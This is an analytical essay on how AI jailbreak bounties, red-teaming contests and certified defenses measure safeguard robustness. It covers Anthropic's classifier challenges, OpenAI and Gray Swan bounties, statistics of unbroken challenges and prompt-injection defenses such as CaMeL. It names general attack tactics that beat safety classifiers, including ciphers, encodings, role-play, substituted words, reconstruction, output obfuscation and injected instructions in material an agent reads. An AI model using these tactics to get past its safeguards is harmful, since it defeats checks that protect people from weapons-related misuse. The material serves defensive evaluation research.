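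The two tests covered different systems. People had spent thousands of hours trying to break the prototype, but the researchers tested the usable version with prompts written in advance, which have the weaknesses of any fixed list. The researchers also replayed a sample of the testers' old prompts against classifiers built with the improved method. Fewer worked, but nobody had designed those prompts to beat the new classifiers. The thresholds are a smaller reason for doubt, because the researchers chose them to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak dataset, within limits on false alarms.

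### The public demonstration

The demo ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and had eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on 5 February it promised $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four entrants did so in the last two:

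- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working as a team, used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.
- Hunter Senft-Grupp used one that Anthropic called borderline, because it needed parts of the answer to the last question and substantial changes for some others.
- Valen Tagliabue and Andres Aldana got detailed answers to every question, but with jailbreaks that did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

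Tagliabue won the $10,000 prize for passing first. Anthropic also paid the two entrants who won neither prize, which brought the total to $55,000. The most successful attacks used ciphers and encodings, role-play, harmless substitutes for dangerous words, and prompt injection.

Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work, but according to a footnote, these figures cover only people who passed at least one level. In total, 13,960 people tried the demo, in more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the 339 figure without the footnote. About one in 85 entrants beat the demo if only those 339 are counted, compared with about one in 3,500 if everyone who tried it is included.

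Anthropic counted only participants who had passed a level, to see how the system did against people with jailbreaking experience. But passing a level measures success rather than experience, so the filter also removed any expert who got stuck on the first question. The larger count of 13,960 participants probably includes many who were just curious.

The automated judging had faults, as SDMI's oracle did. The grader refused to score about 1% of submissions, and about 10% of those on the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. VentureBeat also reported that an interface fault let some people, including the well-known jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator, move up levels without jailbreaking the model. Anthropic rechecked the two entrants who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

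Anthropic gives two reasons why the demo was easier to beat than a deployed product. Entrants learned at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when normally it could have patched them and investigated suspicious accounts. Both points are fair, but a real attacker would also have more than a week to find a jailbreak.

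### The announcement, the coverage and the outcome

Anthropic had announced that a prototype "was robust to thousands of hours of human red teaming for universal jailbreaks". In the same sentence it acknowledged the prototype's high refusal rate and heavy use of compute, and later in the announcement it warned that the classifiers "may not prevent every universal jailbreak". The demo cast doubt on the company's claim, based on automated tests, that the updated system had "a similar level of robustness", but it did not contradict the claim about the prototype or the warning. The demo is only loosely comparable to the earlier red teaming, because it had eight questions instead of ten, covered only chemical weapons, drew far more people and gave them instant scores.

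Press coverage blurred some of these distinctions. On launch day, VentureBeat put "Only 4.4% of jailbreaks successful" in a subheading and merged the prototype with its successor in its description of the test. It also reported, when the demo had only just opened, that the model "had not been broken based on Anthropic's definition".

The Decoder (2025) first reported that no one in the invited bounty "managed to bypass all the safety measures". It later added that someone had bypassed "all the security mechanisms" within "just six days". The update relied on a 9 February post in which Jan Leike, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that someone had passed all eight levels but nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic confirmed a universal jailbreak on 13 February.

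Anthropic's summary, that the system "resisted jailbreaking attempts for five of the planned seven days", is accurate only if a jailbreak means passing every level. All 339 counted participants passed at least one level.

### Why only universal jailbreaks counted

On the day of the announcement, Willison (2025) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers* that he was "disappointed that the goal they set was for a single universal jailbreak". He thought a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps.

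Anthropic chose a universal jailbreak as the criterion because it is most worried about people without scientific training who want to make a weapon. Sharma and colleagues argue that such a person can't tell right answers from wrong ones and needs detailed help with nearly every step. A universal jailbreak provides that help because it removes the model's safeguards.

They illustrate the argument with a process of N steps. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. In the simplest case, where every step requires a detailed answer and the chances are independent, the attacker completes the process with probability 0.6ᴺ, which is about 8% for five steps and 0.6% for ten.

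The same arithmetic also supports Willison's objection. A trained chemist who already knows eight of the ten steps needs only two answers, and the chance of getting both is 0.6², or 36%. The steps also differ in difficulty in practice. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question in the bounty and only four answered the hardest, so an attacker might get most of a procedure from the model and look elsewhere for the rest. The universal criterion suits a complete novice much better than someone with a few gaps in their knowledge.

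The paper itself gives the partial results, which a reader would not guess from the phrase "no universal jailbreak" alone. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report contained answers to more than five.

### How the breaks changed the second generation

In January 2026 Anthropic released a redesigned system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) attributes the redesign to two types of attack that had beaten the original approach. Reconstruction attacks scatter pieces of a forbidden request across harmless-looking material and have the model reassemble them. Output obfuscation attacks make the model disguise its answer, for instance with code words, so that the reply looks harmless to a classifier that is not shown the question.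 Two of the successful methods in the public demo, encodings and substituted words, worked by output obfuscation.

Jailbreaks often make the model's answers worse. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were little reassured by this, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find one that worsens the answers less.

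Their main repair was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%, so they added a cheap first stage that checks everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model already computes while writing:

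p(harmful) = σ( w · ψ + b )

Here ψ is the list of internal values at a given token, w and b are learned from examples, and σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not get a reply flagged.

They also changed the training loss to handle replies with harmless openings. Suppose two replies begin with the same sentences and only one becomes dangerous. The usual loss pushes the probe's score for the shared opening toward 50%. The new loss gives most weight to the places where the probe's harm score is highest, so the opening can keep a low score.

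The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which adds a separate classifier's opinion:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Paid testers attacked four versions. A "high-risk vulnerability" meant an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, answered all eight | Added computing cost (first row = 100) |
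|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The number of serious vulnerabilities found per query fell at each stage, but counts of one, two and five are too small to rank the last three systems. The protected model, the payment scheme and some of the questions also changed between tests.

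Anthropic announced that "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak". For the final system, the paper supports this claim only if "universal" means getting answers to all eight questions, the strictest of several definitions in use. However, Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak in a footnote as one that consistently works on "a majority of target queries" in a domain. The attack that red-teamers found got answers to at least six of the eight questions, which is a majority. Six of eight is also 75%, the share that FAR.AI required in its leaderboard, although FAR.AI used different questions and a different judge.

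The two-stage version also has a zero in the table, but according to another footnote, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it with substantial effort and automated tools. This is a reason to treat the final system's zero as evidence only about what bounty hunters could find. Anthropic also mentions only one universal jailbreak from the first generation's bounty, while the paper lists four more against a later system of the same type.

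The new system improves most clearly on cost. Anthropic advertised an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the older type of system in the table refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and the two intermediate versions refused slightly less than the final version did.

### Bounties behind closed doors

Some of those figures probably come from an invitation-only bounty that Anthropic (2025) ran until 18 May of that year. It offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the older system in the table protected. Participants then moved to Claude Opus 4, which the next two systems protected. Anthropic's announcement includes no result, so readers can only infer one from the 2026 paper.

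OpenAI has run a series of private bounties on biological risks. One of them, *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), invited vetted testers to attack ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out online tasks. The first tester to make the model answer ten questions with a single jailbreak prompt, starting from an empty chat, would receive $25,000. The first team to do it with several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI might also pay for partial wins. Every tester had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering prompts, replies, findings and communications.

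The rules then changed from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the prizes but required the answers to come "without prompting moderation", so an attack that set off OpenAI's monitoring would not count. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the ten questions to five. The first change makes winning harder and the second presumably makes it easier, so even someone who knew the results could not simply compare the models. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000.

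OpenAI added no results to any of these announcements, so they don't show whether testers broke the models, failed, or hardly tried. Publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons would be dangerous, but OpenAI could report the number of successes and the hours spent without revealing any method. Unlike SDMI's entrants, OpenAI's testers can't give up the prize and publish, because they agree to secrecy before they begin.

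### An open contest with 62,000 breaks

Between 8 March and 6 April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran a challenge that anyone could enter. The targets were 22 anonymous models from eight companies, working as agents with simulated tools in 44 scenarios. Entrants tried to make the models leak private data, take forbidden actions or produce prohibited content, and a single violation counted as a break. AI judges gave instant verdicts, and experts from the UK and US government institutes heard appeals.

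*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly. By those totals, 3.4% of attempts worked, but the paper gives an average success rate of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts. Attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

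Most of the $171,800 in prizes in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* went to those who broke the most combinations of model and behavior, and a break of a weak model earned as much as a break of a strong one. The first person to break one model on all of a week's targets received only $300. These rules encouraged people to collect many easy breaks, so the contest was good at finding a wide range of weaknesses but less good at showing how long the best-defended model would last against a determined expert. The organizers also set aside $10,000 for examples of harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused.

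The table puts the main programmes side by side. A dash means that the announcement gives no terms.

| Programme | Access | Secrecy | Prize | Success criterion | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first bounty | 405 invited | — | Up to $15,000 | One jailbreak for ten questions | None found; partial results given |
| Anthropic, demo, February 2025 | Anyone | Asked to follow a disclosure policy | $10,000 and $20,000, plus later awards | Eight questions; more for a universal jailbreak | Four passed, one with a universal jailbreak |
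| Anthropic, May 2025 | Invited | — | Up to $25,000 | Universal jailbreak | None in the announcement; probably part of the 2026 paper |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Vetted | Non-disclosure agreement | $25,000 | One prompt for ten questions | None in the announcements |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Vetted | Non-disclosure agreement | $25,000, later $50,000 | One prompt for five questions | None in the announcement |
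| OpenAI, continuing programme, July 2026 | Vetted | Non-disclosure agreement | $50,000 | Universal jailbreak of a set challenge | None in the announcement |
| Gray Swan and UK institute, 2025 | Anyone | Breaks private until 30 days after the end | $171,800 shared | One forbidden act by an agent | Over 62,000 breaks; all 22 models failed |

The Gray Swan contest counted single violations instead of universal jailbreaks and covered different harms, so its results don't show that Anthropic's classifiers were weaker than claimed.

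The organizers built a private benchmark of 4,700 attacks from the successful jailbreaks. When they replayed these attacks, most models, including two that had not been in the contest, violated nearly every policy within 10 to 100 queries.

### Repeat contests and the supply of testers

A follow-up contest covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports 8,648 successful attacks by 464 people on 13 models. That is 3.2% of the 271,588 chats, or 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks that people submitted. To spread the effort more evenly across the models, the organizers gave each entrant a different set of false names for them, which changed the default target.

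Again, every model failed at least once. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), stresses how sharply the models differed. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that worked on weaker models seldom worked on more robust ones. Organizers might therefore learn more from each successful attack if they concentrated the prizes on the most robust model.

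These contests have become routine. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. In October 2026 Gray Swan opened its largest contest, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan also runs private contests for vetted people who sign non-disclosure agreements, sometimes using models without safeguards.

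Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this work. In the company's first contest, in September 2024, clever testers could usually jailbreak even the best-defended chatbots within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the tester has to set a trap for it to read, such as a web page or forum post. A drop in the number of breaks could therefore mean that models have improved or that fewer capable people are attacking them.

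## What an unbroken challenge proves, and what a mathematical guarantee proves

Anthropic's bounty produced a null result, meaning that its invited testers found no universal jailbreak in the prototype. Members of the public later found one in a different version of the system within a week. Cryptographers were already arguing about how much a null result proves in the 1990s, because companies often advertised a cipher by offering a prize to anyone who could break it.

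### Schneier's argument against cracking contests

In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, Schneier (1998) argued that a product that survives a contest is not obviously more trustworthy than one that never had a contest.

Bruce Schneier considered the rules of cipher-cracking contests unfair. Cryptographers normally follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes that the attacker knows the cipher's design, and they count any weakness as a result, even if the attack is too slow to use in practice. Contest organizers often hide the algorithm and decide in advance what counts as a win. In the mid-1980s, the designers of a cipher called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize for recovering its contents. Nobody won, although cryptographers repeatedly broke FEAL by other methods.

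Organizers also have no control over the analysis. Schneier asked whether 100 hours of work by each of ten people amounts to 1,000 hours of analysis, since they may all have tried the same attacks or may not be competent.

Finally, he thought prizes were poor incentives. At $125 an hour, $10,000 buys two weeks of a competent cryptanalyst's time, which he considered too little even to get through the code. Someone else may also win first. The cryptanalyst could instead earn a guaranteed fee as a consultant or publish a paper about a more interesting system.

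Schneier compared a contest to offering $10,000 to anyone who steals a book from his home. If the book is still there at the deadline, perhaps no burglar heard about the offer, or one broke in and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to take. A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list raised this last possibility as a fourth objection: "a breaker is not likely to tell". Someone good enough to win might earn far more by waiting until the product ships.

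### What contests have found

A contest run by the messaging company Telegram supports both sides. In December 2013, Telegram offered $200,000 to anyone who could decrypt intercepted messages between two of its users. It published the app's source code and a description of the encryption, so Schneier's complaint about hidden algorithms did not apply. According to Telegram's *Security Contest Winter 2013-2014 FAQ*, the company would either find a flaw or get "indirect evidence that decrypting our traffic is no easy task".

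Within days, a programmer found a serious flaw that could not win the prize. Valsorda's *The Most Backdoor-Looking Bug I've Ever Seen* explains how it worked. Two users, Alice and Bob, agree on a secret key by sending messages through Telegram's server. A dishonest server can pose as each user to the other, but it then shares different keys with Alice (K_A) and Bob (K_B), so they can detect the attack by comparing short fingerprints of their keys.

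Telegram had added a step in which each phone combined its key with a number N sent by the server. It used the operation XOR (⊕), which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 wherever they differ. The server could choose Alice's number so that the two keys matched:

N_A = K_A ⊕ K_B ⊕ N_B, so K_A ⊕ N_A = K_B ⊕ N_B

If the keys are four bits long, with K_A = 0110, K_B = 1011 and N_B = 0000, the server sends Alice 1101 and both phones end up with 1011. The fingerprints agree, but the server can read every message.

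Telegram's contest asked people to decrypt traffic from outside, and this attack required control of the server. Telegram paid the programmer $100,000 anyway, according to its *Crowdsourcing a More Secure Future* (2013). The contest had produced a valuable finding, but under its rules the encryption still counted as unbroken.

For the next round, Telegram raised the prize to $300,000 and let contestants act as the server. Nobody had won by February 2015, according to Telegram's *Crypto Contest Ends* (2015). That spring, Jakobsen and Orlandi, in *On the CCA (in)security of MTProto*, audited the source code and found that the encryption did not meet a standard definition of security. An attacker could turn any encrypted message into a different one that decrypted to the same text. They saw no way to read messages with this attack, so it did not contradict the contest's result, and the contest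 had given nobody a reason to report it.

A prize for the best analysis avoids that fault. Schneier and the other designers of the Twofish cipher published the full design and offered $10,000 for the best attack on it, without defining a win. According to *$10,000 Twofish Cryptanalysis Contest*, Fauzan Mirza and Sean Murphy won with a paper on how Twofish derives its internal keys from the main key, which observed that some internal keys occur more often than others. In *Further Observations on the Key Schedule of Twofish* (Whiting, Kelsey and colleagues, 1999), the designers extended the finding and explained why they thought it did not affect security.

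The Twofish prize produced a paper and a reply that other cryptographers could check, whereas an all-or-nothing contest would have produced only the verdict "unbroken". The prize still depended on who chose to enter, and the designers had an interest in calling the finding harmless.

Anthropic's first bounty addressed some of these objections. The company described the system's design to the testers, paid for partial success and published the partial results. But the pay was low by Schneier's standard. Sharma and colleagues report payments of $95,000 in total, or about $20 for each of the estimated 4,720 hours. They also note that an answer earned the reward once it had half the detail an unguarded model would give, so testers had little reason to look for a stronger attack. Cunningham and colleagues report that in its later bounties Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and added a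 bonus for answers with at least 75% of that detail.

The objection that someone may have broken a defense without reporting it is weaker when the model runs on a company's own servers, because the company can search its logs for unreported successful attacks. The logs won't show an idea that a tester saved for later.

### The rule of three

Under the right conditions, a failed attempt to break a product does prove something, and statisticians can calculate how much. Blue Boar, the moderator of a mailing list on software vulnerabilities, claimed otherwise in *Re: Challenge* (2002), writing that a successful attack proves a product is broken but that its "not being broken doesn't prove anything".

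Doctors face the same problem when a new operation has had no complications so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), a group of surgeons reminded their colleagues that zero complications in a series does not mean zero risk. Suppose each of n testers independently has the same chance p of breaking a system. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

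(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the shortcut 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the shortcut when n is above 30. For the 183 active testers in Anthropic's first bounty, it gives an upper limit of 3/183, or 1.6%. If each tester's chance of success had been higher than that, all 183 would have failed less than 5% of the time.

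Other values to try could come from the public demo of February 2025. The number of successes could be one clear universal jailbreak or four full passes, and the number of people could be the 339 Anthropic counted or all 13,960 who tried the demo.

| Assumed chance that one tester succeeds | Chance that 183 testers all fail |
|---|---|
| 4 in 13,960 (0.03%) | 95% |
| 1 in 339 (0.3%) | 58% |
| 4 in 339 (1.2%) | 11% |
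| 3 in 183 (1.6%) | 5% |

Even if the prototype had been as easy to break as the demo, at a rate of 1 in 339, the bounty would more likely than not have produced no successes. That rate is also very uncertain, because one success in 339 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.01% to 1.6%.

The upper limit is also a poor estimate of the actual risk. If the risk were 1.6%, more than 200 of the demo's 13,960 users should have succeeded. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends starting from what is already known about the risk.

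As an invented example, suppose a defense is either weak, so that each tester has a 2% chance of breaking it, or strong, with a 0.1% chance. Outsiders have broken most published defenses, so suppose a reader starts out 90% sure that this one is weak. The chance that all 183 testers fail is 2.5% if the defense is weak and 83% if it is strong. If all 183 do fail, the probability that the defense is weak falls from 90% to 21%. Blue Boar's verdict is therefore too harsh, provided the testers were comparable and independent.

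### Why 183 testers are not 183 equal trials

The testers were not comparable. Sharma and colleagues recruited professors, full-time bug hunters and newcomers to jailbreaking. They had a language model grade most applicants for skill, effort and ethics, and a tester could count as active after only 15 queries. If testers of unequal skill work independently, the 3/n limit still holds for their average chance of success, but the average can hide a single highly skilled tester. Suppose 182 testers have no chance of breaking the system and one expert has a 50% chance. The average is 0.27%, well below the 1.6% limit.

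Shared methods distort the calculation more. Jailbreakers read the same papers and forums, and a published technique that fails for the first tester will probably fail for the next fifty. If 183 people had only ten distinct approaches among them, n would be closer to 10 than to 183, and the exact upper limit would rise from 1.6% to 26%. In the example with the weak and strong defenses, ten failures would lower the probability of a weak defense only from 90% to 88%.

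The result is similarly weaker if some testers who break the defense don't report it. If a successful tester reports the break with probability r, the limit becomes roughly 3/(n × r). With 183 testers, the limit is 3.3% if half of successful testers would report and 16% if only a tenth would.

Finally, the bounty and the demo set different tasks on different systems. The table uses a rate from the demo to show what the bounty could have missed, but it can't establish that the two systems were equally robust.

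### Counting attempts and hours

Companies often report the number of attempts rather than the number of testers, which is much smaller. Testers sent about 198,000 queries to Anthropic's final system of January 2026 without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. If those queries were independent trials, the chance of success per query would be below one in 66,000 by the rule of three.

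The attempts were far from independent trials. A tester may use hundreds of queries to refine one idea, and a single jailbreak attempt can take many messages. The chance of success is also close to zero until someone finds a method that works, and then the same person can succeed repeatedly.

Statisticians correct for repeated observations of the same people by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per person and ρ measures how similar one person's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose 100 testers sent 1,980 queries each. The 198,000 queries would count as about 1,000 independent ones if ρ = 0.1, and about 200 if ρ = 0.5.

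Anthropic's earlier two-stage system shows how misleading the simple calculation can be. The bounty hunters' 569,000 queries would imply a chance of success below one in 190,000 per query, but experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks.

Cunningham and colleagues also limited the count to users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people using the access for other purposes. The same filter would exclude the queries of an attacker skilled enough to rarely trigger the classifiers.

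Hours are also an imperfect measure of testing effort. For the first bounty, Sharma and colleagues divided each tester's time into short intervals, counted the intervals with at least one query, and multiplied that count by the interval length. They chose the length that best matched the hours 69 testers reported in a survey. For the final system, Cunningham and colleagues used five-minute intervals. A tester who thinks for an hour and then sends one query therefore adds five minutes to the total, while one who leaves a script running for an hour adds the full hour.

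Hours from one person are not interchangeable with hours from another. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bug bounties for ordinary software. The number of bugs found grew roughly as the number of researchers raised to the power 1.1, so a bounty with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. Each researcher found only a limited number of bugs in any one programme, and further finds quickly became less likely. Maillart and colleagues think that each person brings a particular set of skills and exhausts what those skills can reveal.

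If jailbreaks behave the same way, 3,000 hours from 300 people are a much better test than 3,000 hours from three. The evidence is indirect, because the study had no data on how long researchers spent, and programmes with more bugs may attract more researchers. It still suggests that a developer who publishes total hours should also publish the number of testers, their experience and the approaches they tried.

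### A guarantee from random noise

Certified robustness avoids the problem of counting failed attacks, because the proof also covers attacks that nobody has thought of. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed a widely used method for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They start with an ordinary classifier f and build a second classifier, g, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer:

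g(x) = the class c for which P( f(x + η) = c ) is largest, where η is Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

Attackers beat earlier randomized defenses by averaging over the random draws. Randomized smoothing makes this averaging part of the defense, and its proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defense.

Suppose f gives the same answer on a share p of the noisy copies, where p is more than half. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. The old and new clouds overlap, so a small shift can change only a limited share of the votes. Cohen and colleagues proved that, however f behaves, the original answer keeps at least this share:

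new share ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ / σ )

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the shift in the L2 norm, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The answer can't change while its share stays above one half. Setting the right-hand side to one half gives the guaranteed radius:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

If σ = 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and R is 0.64. The original answer keeps at least 75% of the votes after a shift of 0.3 and at least 61% after a shift of 0.5, and no shift smaller than 0.64 can change the answer.

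Nobody can test every noisy copy, so the developer has to estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 copies all give the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.001^(1/1000), or 0.993, which makes R about 1.23. This is the same calculation as the rule of three, with a stricter confidence level. It is valid because a computer draws each copy's noise independently from a known distribution, which no organizer can do with human testers.

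### How a certified claim can fail

No attack within the certified radius can refute a certificate whose proof and code are correct, apart from the small chance that an unlucky sample produced a false certificate. A critic has to find an error in the proof or the code, or show that the threat model is irrelevant to real attacks.

A defense's code can fail even when the proof behind it is correct. The proof of randomized smoothing, for example, assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022), Voráček and Hein constructed a case in which the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 although an adversarial example lay 0.8 away. They also proposed a repair that adds almost no running time.

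The threat model is usually the larger problem. An attacker who spreads an L2 change of 0.64 evenly across a 224-by-224-pixel image can alter each value by only about 0.4 of a step on the 255-step brightness scale. A change of eight steps to every value, a common limit in tests of image classifiers, has an L2 size of about 12, roughly 19 times the guaranteed radius. The certificate also does not cover an attacker who rotates the picture or puts a sticker on a road sign, if the resulting change is larger than R.

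A certificate covers only one image, so researchers report the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at a radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by using a ready-made image generator to remove the noise before classification. The classifier either mislabeled the other 29% of images or had no guarantee for them at that radius.

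### Guarantees for language models and agents

Text has no obvious equivalent of a radius, so certificates for language models cover much narrower attacks. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) describes one for hostile text added to the end of a request. The method runs a safety filter on the whole prompt and on versions with the last token removed, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the filter flags a harmful request on its own, an attacker can't get it through by adding up to d tokens to the end, because one of the versions checked is the original request.

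The proof is simple and correct, but it assumes that the filter recognizes the original request as harmful. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request from the start, and rewording was among the main tactics in Anthropic's first bounty. Checking many versions also gives the filter more chances to block a harmless prompt. Anthropic's own classifiers have no such proof. Cunningham and colleagues write that "no defenses are perfectly robust", and they base their claims on red teaming and automated tests.

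Structural guarantees achieve more against prompt injection, because an agent can treat the user's request differently from the material it reads. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system built on this principle. One language model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. A second model, which cannot use tools, reads emails and web pages and extracts the values the program needs. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a written security policy before every action.

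Suppose a user asks the agent to send a report to the address in a colleague's email. A hostile instruction in that email can't add a step that deletes files, because the program already exists. It might still trick the second model into returning the attacker's address, but the software blocks the message unless the policy allows that address to receive the report. This protection doesn't depend on either model recognizing the attack.

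CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Its guarantee covers actions and the flow of data but not the truth of what the agent writes, so a hostile email can still make a summary of that email false. The guarantee also depends on the policy and the user. If a rule allows too much, or a user approves every warning without reading it, the software can carry out a harmful action.

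Other designs restrict the agent more. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) describes six. The simplest lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results. The researchers think general-purpose agents built on current language models probably can't offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend agents built for specific tasks instead.

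None of these designs solves jailbreaking, because in a jailbreak the hostile text is the user's own request, which the model has to read to do anything.

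## The Claude Fable 5 launch claim of June 2026 and the dispute over it

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and announced that testers had found no universal jailbreak. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign users because researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards. Both findings could be true, since a model can have jailbreaks that are not universal. Nobody outside a small group of organizations could use the model again until 1 July.

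### 9 June: the launch claim

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release, so it offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organizations that defend important software and infrastructure. Fable 5, the public version, has safety classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they flag a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anyone who could reliably get past the classifiers would have something close to Mythos 5, so the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on how hard the classifiers were to bypass.

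Anthropic announced that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". In the same paragraph of the announcement, it reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress toward one, and warned that it is "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". It said it aimed to make any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect them before anyone used them widely. In a footnote, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as any prompt, script or harness (software that runs the model) that lets someone use a model "as if its safeguards were not present".

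### What the testers attacked

The system card, published the same day, describes the bounty in more detail. Gray Swan ran it in two parts. In the public part, people attacked Opus 4.8, which was protected by safeguards similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believed represented "on the order of 1,000 hours of effort". Only the private part used Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions was a successful jailbreak.

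The 1,000 hours were therefore an estimate, and most or all of that time was spent attacking a different model. The estimate works out to an average of 36 seconds for each of the 100,000 attempts. If the private submissions took as long, people spent only about 20 hours on Fable 5. Those submissions may have taken much longer, but someone who read only the announcement would assume that all 1,000 hours were spent attacking Fable 5.

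Opus 4.8 was a reasonable substitute in some ways. It had the same main classifier, and Anthropic had chosen tasks that models of about its ability could usually complete, so a failed task probably meant the safeguards had worked. But the first-stage probe, which reads a model's internal activations, had to be trained separately for Opus 4.8. Anthropic also acknowledged that entrants couldn't automate attacks through an API or rewind a conversation after a block.

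Anthropic's automated attacker could rewind and had up to 400 turns for each short task. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their usual safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. This is good evidence that the new safeguards were much stronger than the old ones against that attacker.

Human testers had some success too:

| Testers | Target | Reported effort | Result |
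|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single offensive questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier method | An attack on a flaw in the Firefox browser |

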